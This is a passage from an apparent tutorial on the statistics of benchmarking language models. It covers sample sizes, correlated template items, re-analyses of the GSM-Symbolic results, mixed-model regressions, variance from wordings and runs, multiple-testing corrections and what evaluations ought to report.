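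Items whose results never change add nothing to this test. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to change, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half. A study of detail could save money this way too, although the measured change in accuracy would then apply only to the remaining items. Researchers should choose those items using other models or earlier data. If they keep the items that the tested model solved in one run of the base version, some will have been solved by luck, and accuracy will fall on the next run even if the added detail has no effect.

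### How many items?

The share of items that change also determines how many items a study needs. Call this share f, and the true change in accuracy δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is approximately:

N = 7.85 × f / δ²

| Share of items that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,100 | 800 | 350 |
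| 8% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 700 |
| 16% | 12,600 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

With 1,000 items and a change rate of 8%, the invented example had only about a 61% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop. At the same rate, a run of all 1,319 GSM8K test questions can reliably detect a drop of about 2.2 points, so one run is too small to settle whether new names lower a strong model's accuracy by 1 point. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, can estimate the required number of questions by simulation, with a setting for how closely the two sets of results are linked.

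### Related questions carry less information

These formulas assume the items are unrelated, but questions from one template are related. If a model gets the question about the clerk's pens wrong because of its wording, it will probably also fail when there are 8 boxes instead of 7. So 100 templates with 50 versions each are not 5,000 independent questions.

Let m be the number of versions per template and ρ the correlation between the results of two versions from the same template. If ρ is 0.3, the 5,000 questions carry as much information about accuracy as this many independent ones:

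5,000 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 318

If ρ were 0, the 5,000 questions would count as 5,000 independent questions, and if it were 1, they would count as 100. Extra versions of each template soon add little. With 10 versions per template instead of 50, the same 100 templates would count as about 270 independent questions. Spreading the 5,000 questions over 500 templates, with 10 versions each, would raise that to about 1,350.

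A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations of each question as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

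In a paired test, the difficulty of a template largely cancels out. The relevant correlation is between the effects of the detail on different versions of the same template, and it may be lower than 0.3. A simple way to allow for it is to average the change over all the versions of each template and then analyze the 100 averages. The same applies to different wordings of an item, because they aren't independent.

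### The first statistical critique of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized that accuracy varied between their 50 test sets and that most models did worse on the new questions than on the 100 originals. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) re-examined both findings using the published averages.

Scores on sets of 100 questions will vary somewhat by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score will have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100). For GPT-4o, which scored 95% on the originals, this is 2.2 points, so most scores should fall between about 91% and 99%. The actual scores ran from about 91% to 98%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 74%, the expected range is about 65% to 83%, and the actual scores ran from about 69% to 81%. The actual ranges are slightly narrower, probably because every set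 uses the same 100 templates and so has a similar mix of easy and hard questions.

The critique then tested each model's drop separately. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new questions (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B). The other 21 showed no significant difference. These tests could not pair the questions or account for shared templates because the answers to individual questions weren't available.

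Two of the four significant results also use doubtful figures. In the original results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have the same accuracy on the new questions, 25.6%, with the same spread. Both versions of Llama 3 8B have 74.6%. These look like copying errors. When other researchers later ran the base models, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the new ones, without the large drop first reported, and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4% instead of improving.

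Many small drops can be convincing together even if none is significant alone, so the ICLR Blogposts critique also tested groups of models. It used only one model from each of seven families because different versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes. The p-value for a difference was 0.047 with the largest recent models and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

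Accuracy could also decline because the new questions contain larger numbers. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it can't reproduce the original. The critique measured how often two small models made mistakes in plain addition, then estimated their accuracy on this template. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, compared with 82.1% with the template's numbers. The model's actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template out of 100, so they show that number size could matter, but not how much of the overall decline it explains.

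The large drops on GSM-NoOp, the version with irrelevant statements, were significant under the same tests for all seven models in each group. Statistical tests can't show whether those statements were ambiguous, so this result is compatible with the later re-run in which clearly irrelevant statements did little harm.

### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models again, which gave them the result for every question. They analyzed the results with mixed models. A mixed model is a regression that estimates an effect, such as that of using a new version, while allowing groups of related results to have their own starting levels. Their first formula, in the usual shorthand, is:

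Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

- **Correct** is 1 if the model solved the question and 0 if it didn't. The regression predicts the log of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 90%, for example, means odds of 9 to 1.
- **Variant** is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. Its coefficient is the effect of interest.
- **(1 | Id)** gives each template its own level of difficulty, so the 50 versions of a hard template don't count as 50 separate signs of weakness.

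The templates differed greatly in difficulty. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma 2 27B either got the original and all 50 new versions right or got them all wrong. That would almost never have happened if every question had been equally difficult.

The second formula adds the size of the numbers:

Correct ~ Variant + γ_c + (1 | Id)

To calculate γ, Długosz and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm of every whole number written in digits and add the results. For the question about the pens, γ is log 7 + log 12 + log 9, or about 2.9. With 70 boxes, 120 pens in each and 90 removed, it would be about 5.9, because multiplying each number by 10 adds 1 to its logarithm. Subtracting the average γ over all the questions gives γ_c. The Variant coefficient now compares original and new questions whose numbers are equally large by this measure.

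They used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the coefficients. For each language model, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement from the original 100 and refitted the regression, repeating this 2,000 times. They drew whole templates instead of single questions to keep related versions together. The p-value for a coefficient is twice the share of its estimates that fall on whichever side of zero has fewer.

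All eight models whose performance changed significantly did worse on the new versions. An earlier analysis, which fitted each regression only once, had found significant changes in ten models. One of the extra two was Gemma 2 2B, whose regression had not converged on a reliable solution.

The table shows odds ratios for the eight models. An odds ratio below 1 means a new version is harder than the original. The adjusted columns control for the size of the numbers.

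| Model | Original (%) | New (%) | p | p, corrected for 20 tests | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
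| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

The correction, Holm's method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini has the second-smallest p-value, so its 0.013 becomes about 0.25 (0.013 × 19), and only Phi-2 remains significant.

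The new questions do contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets of questions. Four of the eight models were less accurate on questions with larger numbers. Two of the team's other prompts asked for a short Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. With those prompts, the size of the numbers had no significant effect on any model's accuracy, which suggests that larger numbers lower accuracy mostly by causing arithmetic errors.

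Four of the eight drops are no longer significant after adjusting for number size, but number size doesn't necessarily explain all four. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.59, a good part of the way towards 1. For Gemma 2B, it moves only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated drop remains, though the evidence for it is slightly weaker.

The 12 models outside those eight may also have been affected. Accuracy was lower on the new versions for 19 of the 20 models, with a median drop of about 6 points. With only 100 original questions, few drops of that size can be significant on their own, and the 19 drops aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions. The original study claimed more than these data support, but the data don't show that the drop is zero. Adding templates would help far more than adding versions of the existing ones.

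### Should you add items, wordings or runs?

The right margin of error depends on what the result is meant to describe. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions that could have been included. If the wording is fixed, the margin for the exact questions only has to account for variation between repeated runs, while the margin for generalized accuracy also has to account for the choice of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models partly because these models can estimate how much of the variance comes from each such source.

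Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses this division to plan a study. A small pilot study estimates how much each source contributes, and a formula then predicts the precision of larger designs. For N items, V wordings of each and R runs of each version, a simple form is:

variance of the average = item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(N × V) + run/(N × V × R)

When the average measures the effect of a detail, "item" is how much that effect varies between items, and "wording" is how much it varies between wordings. "Item × wording" covers items on which one wording has an unusual effect, and "run" is the random variation between repeats. Each term shrinks only when the numbers below it grow.

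The next table applies the formula to invented values and gives standard errors in points. The variances are 0.01 for item, 0.01 for item × wording and 0.06 for run, which add up to the 0.08 in the opening example. In the last column, the true effect of the detail varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Items × wordings × runs | Effect is the same in every wording | Effect varies between wordings |
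|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 × 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 × 1 × 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 500 × 4 × 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 500 × 1 × 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The last three designs cost the same. Adding items is always at least as useful as adding runs, because it reduces every term that extra runs reduce, and others as well. But it doesn't reduce the wording term, so in the last column even a million items in one wording would leave a standard error of 1 point. Extra runs make most sense when there are no more good items or wordings to add.

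*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data from MMLU. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy, and wording for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

Messing then compared three ways to use the same number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first and wordings later. Asking as many different questions as possible stopped reducing the error once every question had been used, and with many calls its error was about twice that of the method that went on to add wordings.

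Messing left out a fifth wording. It didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many replies were cut off before giving one. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. A pilot study can therefore lead researchers to add more wordings when the real problem is the scoring.

The balance may be different for the effect of a detail, where much of the difference in difficulty between items cancels out. In the earlier example, the effects of a country were −3, −4, −1 and −4 points across the four wordings. The standard error from wording alone would be about 0.7 points and, with so few wordings, the 95% interval would extend a little over 2 points each way.

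Four wordings also give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters. In the simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance between four prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases.

Its simulation also shows why agreement between runs can be misleading. Scores from one prompt and one model had an agreement of about 0.93 across five runs, where 1 is complete agreement. The estimated reliability across other acceptable prompts and models was 0.74 for a single run. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These figures concern how well scores rank individual texts, so they don't measure the benefit of adding items.

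Ignoring wording makes intervals too narrow, and more data can make this worse. A simulation by Messing used people's comparisons of pairs of chatbot answers to test intervals based on a single prompt and a single judge model. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the average over all prompts and judges about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one prompt and judge.

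### Variation between runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary between repeats of the same test by running each set-up 30 times on six tasks. The set-ups were ten prompting methods on GPT-4.1 Nano and a plain prompt on 12 reasoning models. In one comparison on multi-step factual questions, the better prompting method won only 77% of the paired runs. A researcher who ran each method once would have had almost a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win.

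Individual answers can be unstable even though repeats account for little of the variance in their analysis, at 1.2% in the comparison of prompting methods and 0.6% in the comparison of models. These figures appear to count only differences in a run's overall score. If one run solves item A and fails item B, and the next run does the reverse, the difference falls into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance.

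Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In several cases, scores varied at least as much as they did at a temperature of 0.7. One possible reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model's answer can therefore depend on the hardware, or on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time.

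Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it would always answer correctly when that chance is above one half and incorrectly when it is below. Repeated runs would agree, but the variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging several runs at the temperature people will use is better.

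Averaging is especially useful in a paired comparison, where random variation between answers is often the largest remaining source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for comparing two models on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. Without pairing or averaging, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

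A study of detail should also run the base version of each question twice, to measure how often results change when no detail has been added. If 6% of results change between two identical runs, it is much less surprising that 8% of results change after adding a country. This check needs no new questions.

### Testing many details at once

A study that tests ten details on five models makes 50 comparisons. If no detail had any effect, about 2.5 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92%.

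Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, which suits a claim that a particular detail matters. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it suits a first search for details worth testing again. *evalci* applies either method to all the comparisons, not only those a researcher chooses to report. Corrections don't help if the researcher has already dropped uninteresting results, so it is best to choose the main comparison and the number of items before the experiment.

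### What to report

Readers need enough information to repeat the comparison and to see which choices could have changed it:

- **Versions:** the full text of every version, including the fillers and other controls, and how people checked that the correct answer stayed the same.
- **Exclusions:** how many items the researchers removed, why, and whether they decided before seeing the results.
- **Counts:** the number of items, templates, wordings and runs, as separate figures.
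- **Effects:** the average change in points, the change for each wording, and how many items became wrong or right.
- **Intervals:** a 95% interval for each change, with a statement of whether it allows for shared templates, wordings and repeated runs.
- **Tests:** every comparison made, and the method of correcting for their number.
- **Model settings:** the exact model version, the dates of use, the temperature, the reasoning setting and any system instructions.
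- **Scoring:** the rule for finding the answer in a reply, and the share of unreadable replies for each version.

Intervals are particularly important when a result isn't significant. An interval from −0.5 to +0.4 points is good evidence that a detail does little harm on average, while one from −6 to +4 is too wide to tell. Reporting only "no significant difference" would make the two look the same.
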